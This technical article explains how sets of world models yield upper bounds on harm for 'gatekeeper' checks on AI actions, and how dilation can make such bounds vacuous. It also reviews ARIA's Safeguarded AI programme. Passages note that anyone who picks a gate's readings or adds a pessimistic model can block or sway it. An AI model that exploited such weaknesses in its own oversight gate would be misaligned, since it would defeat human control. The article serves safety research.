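# Dilation and uninformative harm bounds in imprecise world models for AI safety

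## How a set of world models yields a bound on harm

An AI system that runs part of a power grid or a hospital's drug supply can do damage with a single action. Several proposals in AI safety therefore put an automatic check between the system's decision and its execution. The check estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Often nobody knows enough about the world to justify one exact probability, so the check can instead use the upper end of a range of probabilities. The mathematics of such ranges is called the theory of imprecise probability. New evidence can widen the range no matter what the evidence turns out to be, an effect statisticians call dilation. The upper end can then rise until the check blocks every action, including harmless ones.

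### World models, harm events and gates

A *world model* is a mathematical description that gives probabilities for what happens after an action. For a power grid, it might cover the state of the lines, the demand over the next hour and the chance that a line trips when its neighbour goes out of service. A *harm event*, H, is a set of outcomes that people have marked in advance as unacceptable, such as a blackout or an injury. The people responsible also set a threshold, the highest probability of harm they will tolerate. A *gate* refuses an action when the calculated bound on the probability of H exceeds that threshold.

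The best-funded plan discussed here is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the programme's thesis, which is to build a "gatekeeper". Frontier AI models would help human experts write a world model and a list of safety criteria. Other models would search for a proof that an AI controller, placed in that world, keeps the probability of harm below a stated figure. A small, trusted program would check the proof. If verification failed while the system was running, a backup policy with stronger guarantees but poorer performance would take over.

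Dalrymple argued for using a world model because a specification that mentions only a system's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, such as resistance to small changes in the input, but no physical kind of safety. Injuries happen in the environment, so the mathematics has to include the environment. He also thought little of the usual alternative, which is to test a system on a finite list of questions and count the unsafe answers. An unsafe answer proves that there is a problem, but finding none gives little confidence about prompts that nobody tried. The gatekeeper approach's guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so Dalrymple wanted teams of humans to audit that model.

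### From one probability to a range

A single world model gives a single probability of harm. A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions, none preferred to another, that together represent what somebody believes. Call the set K. For any event A it yields two numbers:

L(A) = inf { P(A) : P in K }

U(A) = sup { P(A) : P in K }

The *lower probability* L(A) and the *upper probability* U(A) are the smallest and largest probabilities of A across the members of K. (The symbols inf and sup mean minimum and maximum, but also cover sets that approach a limit without reaching it.) Either of L and U determines the other, because U(A) = 1 − L(not A). If K has only one member, L and U are both equal to its ordinary probability.

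Mathematicians usually require a credal set to be closed, so that it contains its limits, and convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members. Someone who thinks two distributions are possible, and has no view on which is likelier, has no grounds for ruling out a mixture of them. Adding the mixtures doesn't change U, and so doesn't affect the gate, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term.

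Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows why a range can be more informative than a single probability. An urn holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. The credal set for drawing red contains every probability from 0 to 1, so L = 0 and U = 1. This is a *vacuous bound*, meaning that it rules out no probability. If the observer learns that at most 25 balls are red, the interval shrinks to [0, 0.25]. If she instead counts exactly 50 red balls, the interval is the single point 0.5. A Bayesian who knows nothing about the proportion and assigns 0.5 to red by default reports the same number as one who has counted 50 red balls.

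Evidence enters through the *generalized Bayes rule*, which conditions every member of the set on what has happened. After evidence e, each P gives harm the probability P(H and e) / P(e), and the *harm bound* is the largest of these:

U(H | e) = sup { P(H and e) / P(e) : P in K }

The rule applies only if every member gives e a positive probability, since otherwise the fraction is undefined. The gate computes U(H | e) separately for each proposed action and refuses the action if the result exceeds the threshold. When the bound is vacuous, U(H | e) is 1, so the gate refuses the action if the threshold is below 1.

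### Three models and two verdicts

Suppose an AI controller proposes to take a transmission line out of service for an hour, and the harm event is a blackout. Engineers have three world models. In model A, the neighbouring lines carry the load easily. In model B, they run close to their limits. In model C, a protective relay is misconfigured and cuts off the district one time in five. The engineers start with equal weights on the models, then take load readings that have probability 0.90 under A, 0.09 under B and 0.01 under C. Bayes's rule multiplies each starting weight by the corresponding probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving posterior weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

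| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.00200 |

The contributions add up to 0.00218, well below the threshold of 0.01, so a gate that uses the Bayesian average allows the action. A gate that uses the credal set of the three models takes the upper end of the interval [0.0001, 0.2] as its harm bound and blocks the action.

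Model C supplies more than nine tenths of the average, so even the Bayesian result depends mostly on C. If C's weight rose to about 5 per cent, with the ratio of A's weight to B's unchanged, the average would reach the threshold and the two gates would give the same result.

They disagree because the generalized Bayes rule conditions each model but never ranks them. C gave the actual readings a probability of only 1 per cent, so a Bayesian would give it less weight, but the credal set treats C the same as before. The convex set contains every possible choice of starting weights, and the harm bound is the answer from the most pessimistic choice, which is extreme. Someone who split the remaining weight evenly between A and B would have had to start about 72 per cent sure of C for the average to reach 0.01 after these readings, and almost certain of C for it to get close to 0.2.

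### Why anyone accepts the worst case

The reason to use the worst case is that the weighted average depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold. The figure 0.0022 is the right probability of harm if one of the three models is true and the starting weights were sound. The first condition, that the true world is one of the hypotheses under consideration, is called *realizability*. It is almost certainly false for a power grid, and it is unattainable for an AI system acting in the open world, because the world contains more detail than any model of it. The weights don't show whether realizability holds, since they add up to one over whatever models are on the list. More data will push them towards the model that best predicts the data, but a model can predict ordinary days very well while being badly wrong about rare disasters.

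Suppose the true probability of a blackout is 0.05, because of a fault that none of the three models describes. The average is then too low by a factor of about 23, but the harm bound of 0.2 still holds because 0.05 lies below it. A credal set can include the true distribution even if nobody has written that distribution down, provided the set is broad enough. For example, the statement "at most 25 balls are red" covers the urn with 17 red balls without listing it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built a theory of learning on this idea. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in an online reference work for mathematicians, describes the theory as reinforcement learning for the case where the true distribution need not lie in the agent's model class. Each hypothesis in the theory is a set of environments that fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open.

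Using a credal set weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it. Someone who uses the average has to assume that the models and the weights are both right, while someone who uses the credal set has to assume only that the true probability does not exceed the upper probability. If the true probability of a blackout were 0.5, both gates would use a figure that is too low.

Another reason to use a set of models, which would apply even if the list of models were complete, is that some uncertainty comes without probabilities. Economists call this *Knightian* uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Dalrymple's mathematical version is that not every space of possibilities comes with a probability measure, or even with a natural measure of size from which to define a uniform one. For instance, no uniform distribution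 exists over all the whole numbers, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one.

Even on a limited range, the result of spreading the weight evenly depends on the choice of scale. Say a component fails between 1 and 10 times a year. An engineer who spreads her belief evenly over the failure rate gets a median of 5.5 failures a year. If she spreads it evenly over the time between failures, from a tenth of a year to a year, the median is about 1.8. Nothing about the component gives her a reason to prefer either answer. Spreading the weight evenly arguably works even worse for an attacker's choices, since the attacker may pick whatever the defender thought unlikely.

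A Bayesian can reasonably reply that the gate has to return yes or no, so whoever sets it is making a bet whether or not she writes down weights. Using the worst case also gives anyone who can add a model to the set great influence over the bound. If someone adds a fourth model with a harm probability of 0.9 and a weight of one in a million, the average moves by less than a millionth, but the harm bound jumps from 0.2 to 0.9. Model C might reflect a serious engineering concern or a careless mistake, and it counts the same toward the bound either way.

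So using the worst case seems best suited to possibilities that have no weights, and to models whose failures don't show up in everyday data. When the weights are based on long experience with the same kind of decision, a gate that doesn't use them discards good information.

### Which designs use averages and which use sets

Infra-Bayesian agents use sets throughout and choose the policy whose worst expected result is least bad, while a plain Bayesian predictor only averages. The Bayesian guardrail of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues falls in between, since it uses posterior weights to decide which models to keep and then takes the worst of them.

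ARIA's original plan allowed for both credal sets and single probability estimates. Dalrymple listed several ways a machine-learning system might verify that an action is safe. One is the credal-set approach, which combines probabilistic reasoning with an adversarial search for the worst values of the variables that have no probabilities. Another trains neural networks to estimate conditional probabilities, with a guarantee on how quickly the estimates converge on the right value. This gives a single figure, averaged over whatever the world model treats as random. The first version of the thesis allowed only strict bounds, and Dalrymple added estimates of this kind later.

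His most demanding option was a sound upper bound with a proof attached, which can be confused with an upper probability. An upper bound in this sense may be a safe overestimate of one probability that is too hard to compute exactly. An upper probability is the largest value across many distributions, and more computing power does not change it. A gate may well need a provable overestimate of the upper probability, which combines the two.

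To represent both kinds of uncertainty in one system, Dalrymple asked mathematicians for a framework in which each step of a model returns a convex set of distributions instead of a single outcome, and steps can still be chained together properly. He allowed the probabilities in a distribution to total less than one, with the shortfall representing processes that never finish. Researchers had already arrived at much the same structure twice, in programming language theory and in Kosoy and Appel's work on AI safety.

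### The Safeguarded AI programme from 2024 to 2026

Dalrymple published the first version of the thesis in February 2024. The programme, which ARIA now backs with £59m, had three parts: a language and tools for models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to produce the models and verify the controllers; and applications in areas such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials. He also hoped for a scientific consensus, and eventually an international agreement, that the most powerful AI should run only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. He envisaged specifications that put an upper bound on the probability that the AI controller harms someone, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

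ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered a single organisation one £18m grant for the entire machine-learning research agenda, with applications due by 1 October 2025. ARIA never made the award. In an interview that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had come to think it more likely than not that no team would be selected. Frontier models had exceeded his expectations for a year, and he now expected many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop to arrive soon without it. They stopped after ARIA's technology chief asked why they did not simply do so.

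ARIA then dropped its planned call for cyber-physical projects, in which software controls physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it made the change because the original plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this proved wrong. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

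Version 2.0 of the thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann confirms that the machine-learning area is cancelled and its £18m moved to the tools. She judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" than before, and redirects the programme towards making society more resilient. The mathematical aims are almost unchanged. She still wants a framework that represents both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and specifications that can put an upper bound on the probability of harm. Her list of frontiers includes the move from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

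The later news is mostly about security. ARIA has put £22m into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on Android phones. Through a further call, which it reviews in quarterly batches, ARIA is seeking components whose key security properties come with machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions about the attacker. ARIA's *Funded projects* list of September 2026 still includes imprecise probability among the group's areas of expertise. It shows Sam Staton's Oxford project on categorical probability as active and Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety as closed. Several other theory projects are also marked closed, and the label need not mean anything went wrong.

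The shift matters for harm bounds because proofs about code usually don't need them. A cryptographic library either meets its specification or doesn't, and checking this doesn't require a credal set. Imprecise models would be more useful in physical applications such as controlling a power grid. ARIA dropped its planned call for new projects of that kind but let existing ones finish on schedule, and Ammann still intends to expand into cyber-physical systems as the tools mature. She names scientific modelling, in fields such as epidemiology and climate, as another frontier, and expects that uncertain causes there may require richer ways of representing uncertainty. For now, the programme funds mathematics that could be used to state an imprecise harm bound, but its main demonstrations are in a field that mostly doesn't need one.

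## Testing whether an observation will widen the bound

A gate in continuous use recalculates its harm bound every time a sensor reports or a test finishes. Before installing a sensor, engineers can check whether an observation will cause dilation instead of sometimes narrowing the range of probabilities, as they would normally expect. They can do this in advance because the calculation needs the models and the list of possible results, but not the result itself.

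### The definition of dilation

Suppose an observation has several possible results, exactly one of which will occur, and every member of the credal set K gives each result a positive probability. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, define dilation by comparing the range for an event before and after the observation. The observation dilates harm, H, if for every result b

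L(H | b) ≤ L(H) ≤ U(H) ≤ U(H | b)

and at least one of the outer inequalities is strict. If both are strict for every b, the dilation is *strict*. The new range always contains the old one and extends beyond it, at one end or at both. Usage varies, and some writers, including Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, keep the word for the strict form.

Dilation cannot occur with a single distribution, because L and U are equal both before and after the observation. If an alarm raises the probability of harm, silence must lower it, because the average of the two posterior probabilities, weighted by the probability of each result, equals the prior probability.

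A gate uses only the upper end of the range, so an observation that only pushes the lower end down does not affect it. Many harm events start with a lower probability of 0, which cannot fall, so strict dilation is impossible for them. Their harm bound may still rise after every result. The gate's designer should therefore check whether U(H | b) exceeds U(H) for every b, and whether it crosses the threshold.

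All this assumes the generalized Bayes rule. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines dilation relative to the update rule in use, and *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to study other rules.

### Two coins and a monitor

The standard example, from the statistician Peter Walley, is a coin tossed twice. Each toss, taken alone, has probability exactly 1/2 of landing heads, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. The credal set contains every distribution that fits this description. The probability of two heads can be anything from 0, if the second toss always lands opposite to the first, to 1/2, if it always matches.

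Now the observer learns that the first toss landed heads. Her probability of heads on the second toss becomes the probability of two heads divided by 1/2, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If the first toss landed tails, the same calculation gives the same range. Either result therefore replaces her precise 1/2 for the second toss with a vacuous range.

A harm bound can widen in the same way. Suppose long experience shows that an action causes harm with probability 0.01. Engineers fit a new monitor, which raises an alarm half the time, and nobody knows how its alarms relate to the harm. The probability that harm and an alarm occur together lies between 0 and 0.01. Dividing by 1/2, the probability of an alarm, gives a range of 0 to 0.02 for the probability of harm after an alarm. Silence also has probability 1/2, so the range after silence is the same. A gate that refuses actions whose upper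 bound on the probability of harm exceeds 0.015 allows this action before the monitor reports and refuses it afterwards, whether or not the alarm sounds.

The general formula follows from limits on joint probabilities that Pedersen and Wheeler set out. If only P(H) and P(b) are known, the probability that both occur can be no more than the smaller of the two, and no less than P(H) + P(b) − 1 or 0, whichever is larger. Dividing by P(b) gives

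U(H | b) = min(1, P(H) / P(b))

L(H | b) = max(0, (P(H) + P(b) − 1) / P(b))

The upper limit depends on how probable the reading was, and a more detailed instrument makes each of its readings less probable. With harm at 0.01, the figures are:

| Equally likely readings | Probability of each | Range for harm after any reading |
|---|---|---|
| No observation | – | 0.01 exactly |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.02 |
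| 10 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 to 1 |

With 100 equally likely readings the bound is vacuous after every one of them, so the gate always refuses.

An alarm that rarely sounds interferes less with the gate. If it sounds one time in ten, the bound after silence is 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, which passes the gate at 0.015. The bound after an alarm is 0.1, and the gate refuses, presumably as intended. The gate refuses after any reading whose probability is below 0.01/0.015, or two thirds. So if the alarm rate is between one third and two thirds, the gate refuses after both readings, and the monitor has made it useless.

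This calculation requires the engineers to know the alarm rate. If they don't, a single yes-or-no reading is enough to make the bound vacuous, because all the harm might occur with a reading that appears only one time in a hundred. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) covers the general case. If an event has a known probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the credal set allows every joint distribution with an observation, then observing any value widens the event's probability range to the full interval from 0 to 1.

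### Where the extra width comes from

No single model in the monitor example gives harm a probability of 0.02 after both readings. A model in which all the harm follows an alarm gives 0.02 after an alarm and 0 after silence. A model in which all the harm follows silence gives the reverse. In each model, the two probabilities must average 0.01. The harm bound takes the highest probability after each reading separately, so it uses the first model after an alarm and the second after silence.

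The models already disagreed before the monitor reported. They agreed about the total probability of harm but not about when the harm would happen, and the range for harm alone did not show this. Constantinos Goutis, a statistician who commented on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, therefore argued that dilation reveals uncertainty and does not create it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld accepted the point in their reply and described dilation as a diagnostic for indeterminacy hidden in the joint probabilities. Whether ending up with the wider range is rational is a separate dispute, which belongs with the question of whether to observe at all.

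If hidden disagreement about the link causes the widening, knowledge of the link should prevent it. Suppose the engineers know only that an alarm never makes harm less likely. They can then discard every model in which harm is more likely after silence than after an alarm. The range becomes 0.01 to 0.02 after an alarm and 0 to 0.01 after silence. The gate then blocks the action after an alarm and allows it after silence, so the monitor is useful even though nobody has measured its accuracy.

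If alarms and harm are independent in every model, the probability of harm stays at 0.01 after either reading. Pedersen and Wheeler argue that several well-known examples of dilation seem paradoxical because they describe two events as independent but use a credal set that allows the events to interact. An engineer who assumes that a monitor is unrelated to the harm has to write that independence into every model, because a specification that leaves out their relationship allows every possible relationship.

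### From the theorems to a test

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, made the first systematic study of when dilation happens. Their results turn on the sign of the link between the event and each result. For a model P, let

D(P, b) = P(H and b) − P(H) × P(b)

If D is positive, result b raises the probability of harm under P. If D is negative, b lowers it, and if D is zero, H and b are independent. In the space of all distributions, those with D = 0 form a surface, called the *surface of independence*, that separates the distributions with positive D from those with negative D.

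Theorem 2.1 gives a necessary condition for dilation. If K is closed and convex and an observation dilates H, then for every result b the surface of independence passes through K, meaning that K contains a member under which H and b are independent.

Under Theorem 2.2, if dilation is strict, any member of K that yields the lowest value of P(H | b) has a negative link between H and b, and any member that yields the highest value has a positive link. The lower end holds because such a member's P(H | b) is below L(H) while its P(H) is at least L(H), so b must have lowered the probability of harm. This also explains Theorem 2.1 for strict dilation. If K is convex, it contains every mixture of a member with a negative link and one with a positive link, and D must pass through zero as the mixture shifts gradually from one to the other.

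Theorem 2.3 gives a sufficient condition. The observation strictly dilates H if, for every result b, at least one member of K with P(H) = L(H) has a negative link with b and at least one member with P(H) = U(H) has a positive link with b.

An engineer with a finite list of models can turn these into a test by computing the sign of D for every model and every result. If D is negative in every model for some result, the harm bound falls after that result, so at least one reading can help the gate. If D is positive in every model for some result, the lower end rises after it, and there is no dilation. When a monitor has only two readings, alarm and silence, a positive D for alarm means a negative D for silence, so if D for alarm has the same sign in every model, one of the readings must lower the bound.

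The credal set usually includes mixtures of the listed models, but it is enough to check the models on the list. A mixture of two models with positive links can have a negative link, as in Simpson's paradox, where a trend that holds in each of two groups reverses in the pooled data. But this cannot change the ranges. Stewart and Nielsen prove in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that conditioning every mixture of a list of models gives exactly the mixtures of the conditioned models, and mixtures don't widen a range.

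Suppose instead that the signs differ. If the probability of harm is precise, all models assign harm the same probability, so each model attains both the lower and upper bound. For a monitor with two readings, one model with a positive link and one with a negative link then satisfy the conditions of Theorem 2.3, so dilation is certain. This happened with the coins and with the first version of the monitor.

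If the probability of harm is a range, the condition in Theorem 2.3 is much harder to satisfy. No single model can have a negative link with every reading, because its values of D add up to zero across the readings. The condition therefore requires at least two models that tie for the lowest probability of harm and at least two that tie for the highest. A realistic list of models will rarely have such ties, so the engineer has to look at the strength of the links as well as their signs.

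### Comparing the link with the initial disagreement

Wasserman and Seidenfeld work out the simplest case, in which K consists of two models and their mixtures. One model gives harm a lower probability and a negative link with alarms, and the other gives it a higher probability and a positive link. Suppose both links have size g and the two probabilities of harm differ by e. Dilation occurs exactly when g is greater than e multiplied by the probability of silence, using the larger value if the models disagree about that probability. The uncertainty about the link therefore has to be large compared with the uncertainty about harm.

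For example, suppose two models give harm probabilities of 0.010 and 0.014, and both give an alarm probability of 0.5. Then e is 0.004, and dilation occurs if g exceeds 0.002.

| Size of link, g | Before | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 to 0.014 | 0.008 to 0.016 | 0.012 exactly |
| 0.004 | 0.010 to 0.014 | 0.002 to 0.022 | 0.006 to 0.018 |

With the weaker links, the two models agree completely after silence, and a gate at 0.015 refuses the action only after an alarm. With the stronger links, the gate refuses it after either reading, although the signs are the same in both rows. The second row also shows that the condition in Theorem 2.3 is not necessary for dilation, since dilation occurs even though each end of the initial range belongs to only one model.

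Pedersen and Wheeler claimed to have found a general necessary and sufficient condition for dilation that used only the signs of the links for members of K close to the extremes after each result. *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) showed that the condition fails, using a set of two models. In the example, an event's probability ranges from 0.25 to 0.625 before an observation with two possible results. It ranges from 0.27 to 0.83 after one result and from 0.06 to 0.92 after the other. The signs meet the condition, but the lower end rises from 0.25 to 0.27 after the first result, so by definition this is not dilation.

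If that event were harm, a gate designer would take no comfort from the verdict. The bound goes from 0.625 to at least 0.83 whichever result comes, and whether the lower end moved by 0.02 makes no difference to the gate. It seems better to test the upper end directly. The probability of harm after b, under any model, is its initial probability multiplied by the ratio

S(P, b) = P(H and b) / (P(H) × P(b))

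so the harm bound rises after b exactly when some model on the list has S(P, b) greater than U(H) / P(H). A model that starts at the upper end needs only a positive link. A model that starts at half the bound has to have a reading that more than doubles its probability of harm. Wasserman and Seidenfeld's exact condition for strict dilation, which covers any observation with two results, compares the same kinds of ratio at both ends of the range.

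### Why independent coins always cause dilation somewhere

Theorem 2.4 shows that a careful choice of credal set cannot prevent all dilation in any theory that allows independent coins. Suppose the lower and upper probabilities of some event E differ and lie strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a fair coin and a second, possibly biased, coin are independent of E and of each other under every distribution in the set. Then the second coin's bias can be chosen so that observing the fair coin dilates some event.

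Suppose an event E has lower probability 0.2 and upper probability 0.4, and the auxiliary coin lands heads with probability 0.25. Let G be the event that E happens or the coin lands heads, or both. The probability of G is 0.25 + 0.75 × P(E), which ranges from 0.40 to 0.55. The coin is used only to shift the range so that 1/2 lies strictly inside it. In this example, any probability of heads between 1/6 and 3/8 would do.

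Now let F be the event that either G happens and the fair coin lands heads, or G doesn't happen and the coin lands tails. If G has probability q, then F has probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is 1/2 whatever q is. After heads, F happens if and only if G does, so its probability ranges from 0.40 to 0.55. After tails, F happens if and only if G doesn't, so its probability ranges from 0.45 to 0.60. Whichever way the coin lands, seeing it widens the probability of F from exactly 1/2 to a range that extends below and above 1/2.

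The fair coin dilates F even though it is independent of E and of G. This is consistent with the rule that known independence prevents dilation, because F is not independent of the coin. Heads lowers the probability of F in a model where G has probability 0.40 and raises it in a model where G has probability 0.55.

Dilation can also arise in a practical case, without a logical construction. An operator has two backup generators, exactly one of which is defective, and the probability that it's the left one lies between 0.40 and 0.55. She tosses a fair coin to decide which generator to use. Before the toss, her probability of using the defective one is exactly 1/2. After the toss, it lies between 0.40 and 0.55 if the coin lands on the left one, and between 0.45 and 0.60 if it lands on the right. A gate that blocks any action whose upper bound on this harm exceeds 0.5 would approve the plan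 to toss the coin, then block her from using either generator.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that anyone who insists on avoiding dilation altogether, and accepts that fair coins exist, must use precise probabilities instead of ranges. The mathematics is correct, but the result is less alarming for an engineer than it sounds, because the theorem guarantees only that the coin dilates some event, which a safety specification may never mention. Wasserman and Seidenfeld acknowledge that they had no measure of how often dilation affects the events people care about. They do cite two cases from practice. Kurt Weichselberger and Sigrid Pöhlmann met dilation in an expert system and suggested not gathering the information that caused it, and Michael Lavine found it when predicting data from an exponential distribution. Wasserman and Seidenfeld advised statisticians not to worry about dilation,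 but not to dismiss it either. That advice is probably too relaxed for a gate, since a designer can test the few harm events on the list.

### How much widening, and for how long

In *Divisive Conditioning*, Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997) measured the extent of dilation as the smallest increase in the range's width across the possible results. This is 1 for Walley's coins and for the monitor with a hundred readings, and 0.02 for the monitor with two.

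Similar figures arise for a credal set that statisticians often use, the contamination neighbourhood. It contains all mixtures of a best-guess distribution P, with weight 1 − ε, and any distribution whatever, with weight ε. The range for an event typically has width ε before the observation. After a result b, the width is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε) × P(b))

With ε at 0.01, a result with probability 0.5 roughly doubles the width, to 0.02. A result with probability 0.01 widens it to 0.50, and one with probability 0.001 widens it to 0.91. The new range doesn't always contain the old one, so this isn't always dilation, and a different shape of set can avoid the widening. Still, a long and detailed log is one observation with a huge number of possible results, each very improbable. Wasserman and Seidenfeld also report that, for this type of set, if an observation with many results dilates an event, some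 yes-or-no version of that observation dilates it too.

These calculations put the uncertainty into the joint probabilities of harm and evidence. Engineers often know more than that. They may have a reliable statistical model of how the readings depend on an unknown quantity, such as a failure rate, and be unsure only about its prior distribution. Wasserman and Seidenfeld found that dilation is less common in this case. An event, here a set of possible values of the quantity, does not dilate if some possible data fit every value in the set better than any value outside it.

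Suppose a relay fails on an unknown fraction of its operations. Engineers divide the interval from 0 to 1 into three equal bands, low, middle and high, and assign probability 1/3 to each, but leave the distribution inside each band open. Then they watch the relay operate once. If it fails, the probability of the high band moves from 1/3 to a range of 0.40 to 0.75, and if it works, to a range of 0 to 0.25. Both ranges are wide, but each lies on the expected side of 1/3. The probability of the middle band dilates to a range of 0.20 to 0.50 whichever result they see, because a single operation can be evidence for a high or low failure rate but not for a middling one. This is favorable for harm bounds, because people usually define harm by an extreme, such as a failure rate above a safe limit.

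Dilation can persist even as the sample grows. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed this for some robust Bayesian models, which replace a single starting distribution with a set. Wasserman and Seidenfeld attribute a related result to Luis Pericchi and Peter Walley. With normally distributed data and a contamination neighbourhood around the starting distribution, the upper and lower probabilities of the standard interval estimate move further apart as the sample gets larger.

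A simple example reproduces the effect. Each reading has a standard deviation of 1 around an unknown true value, the best-guess starting distribution for that value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ε is 0.1. The standard 95 per cent interval is the sample average plus or minus 1.96/√n, where n is the number of readings. Before the data arrive, the probability that this interval will contain the true value is exactly 0.95 under every starting distribution, because the method succeeds 95 per cent of the time whatever the true value is. If the sample average then turns out to be 0, the most favourable case, that probability ranges from about 0.82 to 0.98 after 100 readings, from 0.36 to almost 1 after 10,000, and from 0.05 to almost 1 after a million.

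This happens because the contaminating distribution can put all its weight on a value just outside the interval. However large the sample, that value fits the data about 15 per cent as well as the best-fitting value does. The best-guess distribution spreads its weight over a wide range of values, and a large sample rules out nearly all of them, so its average fit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With a large enough sample, the contaminating distribution therefore outweighs the best-guess distribution, even though it starts with only a tenth of the total weight.

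Under the same assumptions, data narrow the bound when the harm event has a fixed definition. If harm means that the true value exceeds 0.5, its probability ranges from about 0.28 to 0.38 before the data. After 100 readings that average 0, the upper end is about four in a million. The bound for the interval estimate doesn't improve this way because the interval shrinks as data accumulate, so there is always a plausible value just outside it. A designer who uses a contamination set can therefore expect data to settle whether a quantity is above a fixed limit, but shouldn't rely on the gate to certify ever finer estimates of it.

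### When the whole set spreads out

Dilation concerns one event. A credal set can also spread out as a whole, and Stewart and Nielsen call this *distention*. They measure the distance between two distributions by the largest disagreement between them about any event:

d(P, Q) = sup { |P(A) − Q(A)| : A any event }

The diameter of a credal set is the largest such distance between two of its members. An observation *distends* the set if every possible result would increase the diameter.

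Dilation does not imply distention, and distention does not imply dilation. The monitor with two readings dilates harm, but the diameter of its credal set is 0.02 both before and after the reading. The models already differed by 0.02 in the probability that harm and the alarm would match, and the reading turned this into a difference in the probability of harm. The monitor with 100 readings increases the diameter from 0.02 to 1, so it both dilates harm and distends the set. Stewart and Nielsen give an example of distention alone. The distance between two models rises from 0.100 to 0.167 after one result and to 0.107 after the other, although no observation dilates any event.

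Distention matters less for a gate with one harm event, since the growing disagreement may concern something harmless. It matters more when a specification lists dozens of harms, or when a procedure requires the models to agree within some tolerance before anyone acts. Stewart and Nielsen point out that someone who controls the experiment could then block a group's decision by choosing an observation that increases disagreement among its members whatever the result. Anyone who can choose which readings a gate receives could do the same.

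David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that Bayesians who start from different distributions will, under certain conditions, eventually agree. They measured agreement by the distance d, so distention is the short-run contrast to their theorem, although statisticians have often called dilation the opposite of this long-run convergence of opinions. Stewart and Nielsen note that short-run dilation is compatible with long-run agreement.

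Schervish and Seidenfeld extended the theorem to convex sets built from finitely many distributions, provided that any event with probability zero under one of them has probability zero under all. Two models that give a coin different fixed biases fail this condition, even though both give every finite sequence of heads and tails a positive probability. Over an endless series of tosses, each model gives probability one to a long-run frequency that has probability zero under the other. World models that treat readings as independent and give them different fixed probabilities also fail the condition. The generalized Bayes rule keeps all of these models, so more readings of the same kind will not make their predictions converge.

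## Choosing the shape of the set

Engineers often trust one model more than any other. They can take it as the *nominal model*, P0, and build the credal set by adding every distribution close to it. The choice of how to define "close" affects dilation more than the distance does. Two sets can give the same harm bound before any data arrive, but after ten readings one bound can be unchanged while the other is vacuous.

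### Three ways to be close to a nominal model

The *contamination neighbourhood* from the previous section consists of the mixtures (1 − ε)P0 + εQ, with no restriction on Q. The harm bounds before and after a result b are

U(H) = (1 − ε) P0(H) + ε

U(H | b) = ((1 − ε) P0(H and b) + ε) / ((1 − ε) P0(b) + ε)

In the worst case, Q puts all its weight on outcomes where b occurs and harm follows. This adds ε to both the numerator and the denominator.

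A *total-variation neighbourhood* contains every distribution that differs from the nominal model by at most δ on any event. Its worst member takes δ of probability away from harmless outcomes in b and gives it to harmful ones, so

U(H) = min(1, P0(H) + δ)

U(H | b) = min(1, P0(H | b) + δ / P0(b))

The second formula requires P0(b) to be greater than δ. Otherwise some members give b a probability of zero, and the generalized Bayes rule no longer applies. Pelessoni and Vicig show in *Conditioning and Dilation with Coherent Nearly-Linear Models* that the most cautious consistent way to extend the rule then gives a vacuous bound, unless b settles whether harm occurs.

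A *density-ratio neighbourhood* limits relative odds. For any two events A and B, each member must satisfy P(A)/P(B) ≤ k × P0(A)/P0(B). The worst member makes every harmful outcome k times as likely relative to every harmless one, which multiplies the odds of harm by k:

U(H) = k P0(H) / (k P0(H) + 1 − P0(H))

U(H | b) = k P0(H | b) / (k P0(H | b) + 1 − P0(H | b))

The two formulas have the same form because conditioning on b removes the outcomes outside b without changing the relative odds of the rest. The data affect this bound only by changing the nominal probability of harm.

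### The same starting bound with different data

Suppose the nominal model assigns harm a probability of 0.0001 and treats a series of yes-or-no readings as irrelevant to harm. Each reading is equally likely to be yes or no, so any sequence of ten has nominal probability 2^-10, or about 0.00098. Setting ε = 0.001, δ = 0.001 and k = 11 makes the three starting bounds almost equal. Contamination gives 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0010999, total variation gives 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, and the density-ratio set gives 0.0011/(0.0011 + 0.9999) ≈ 0.0010989.

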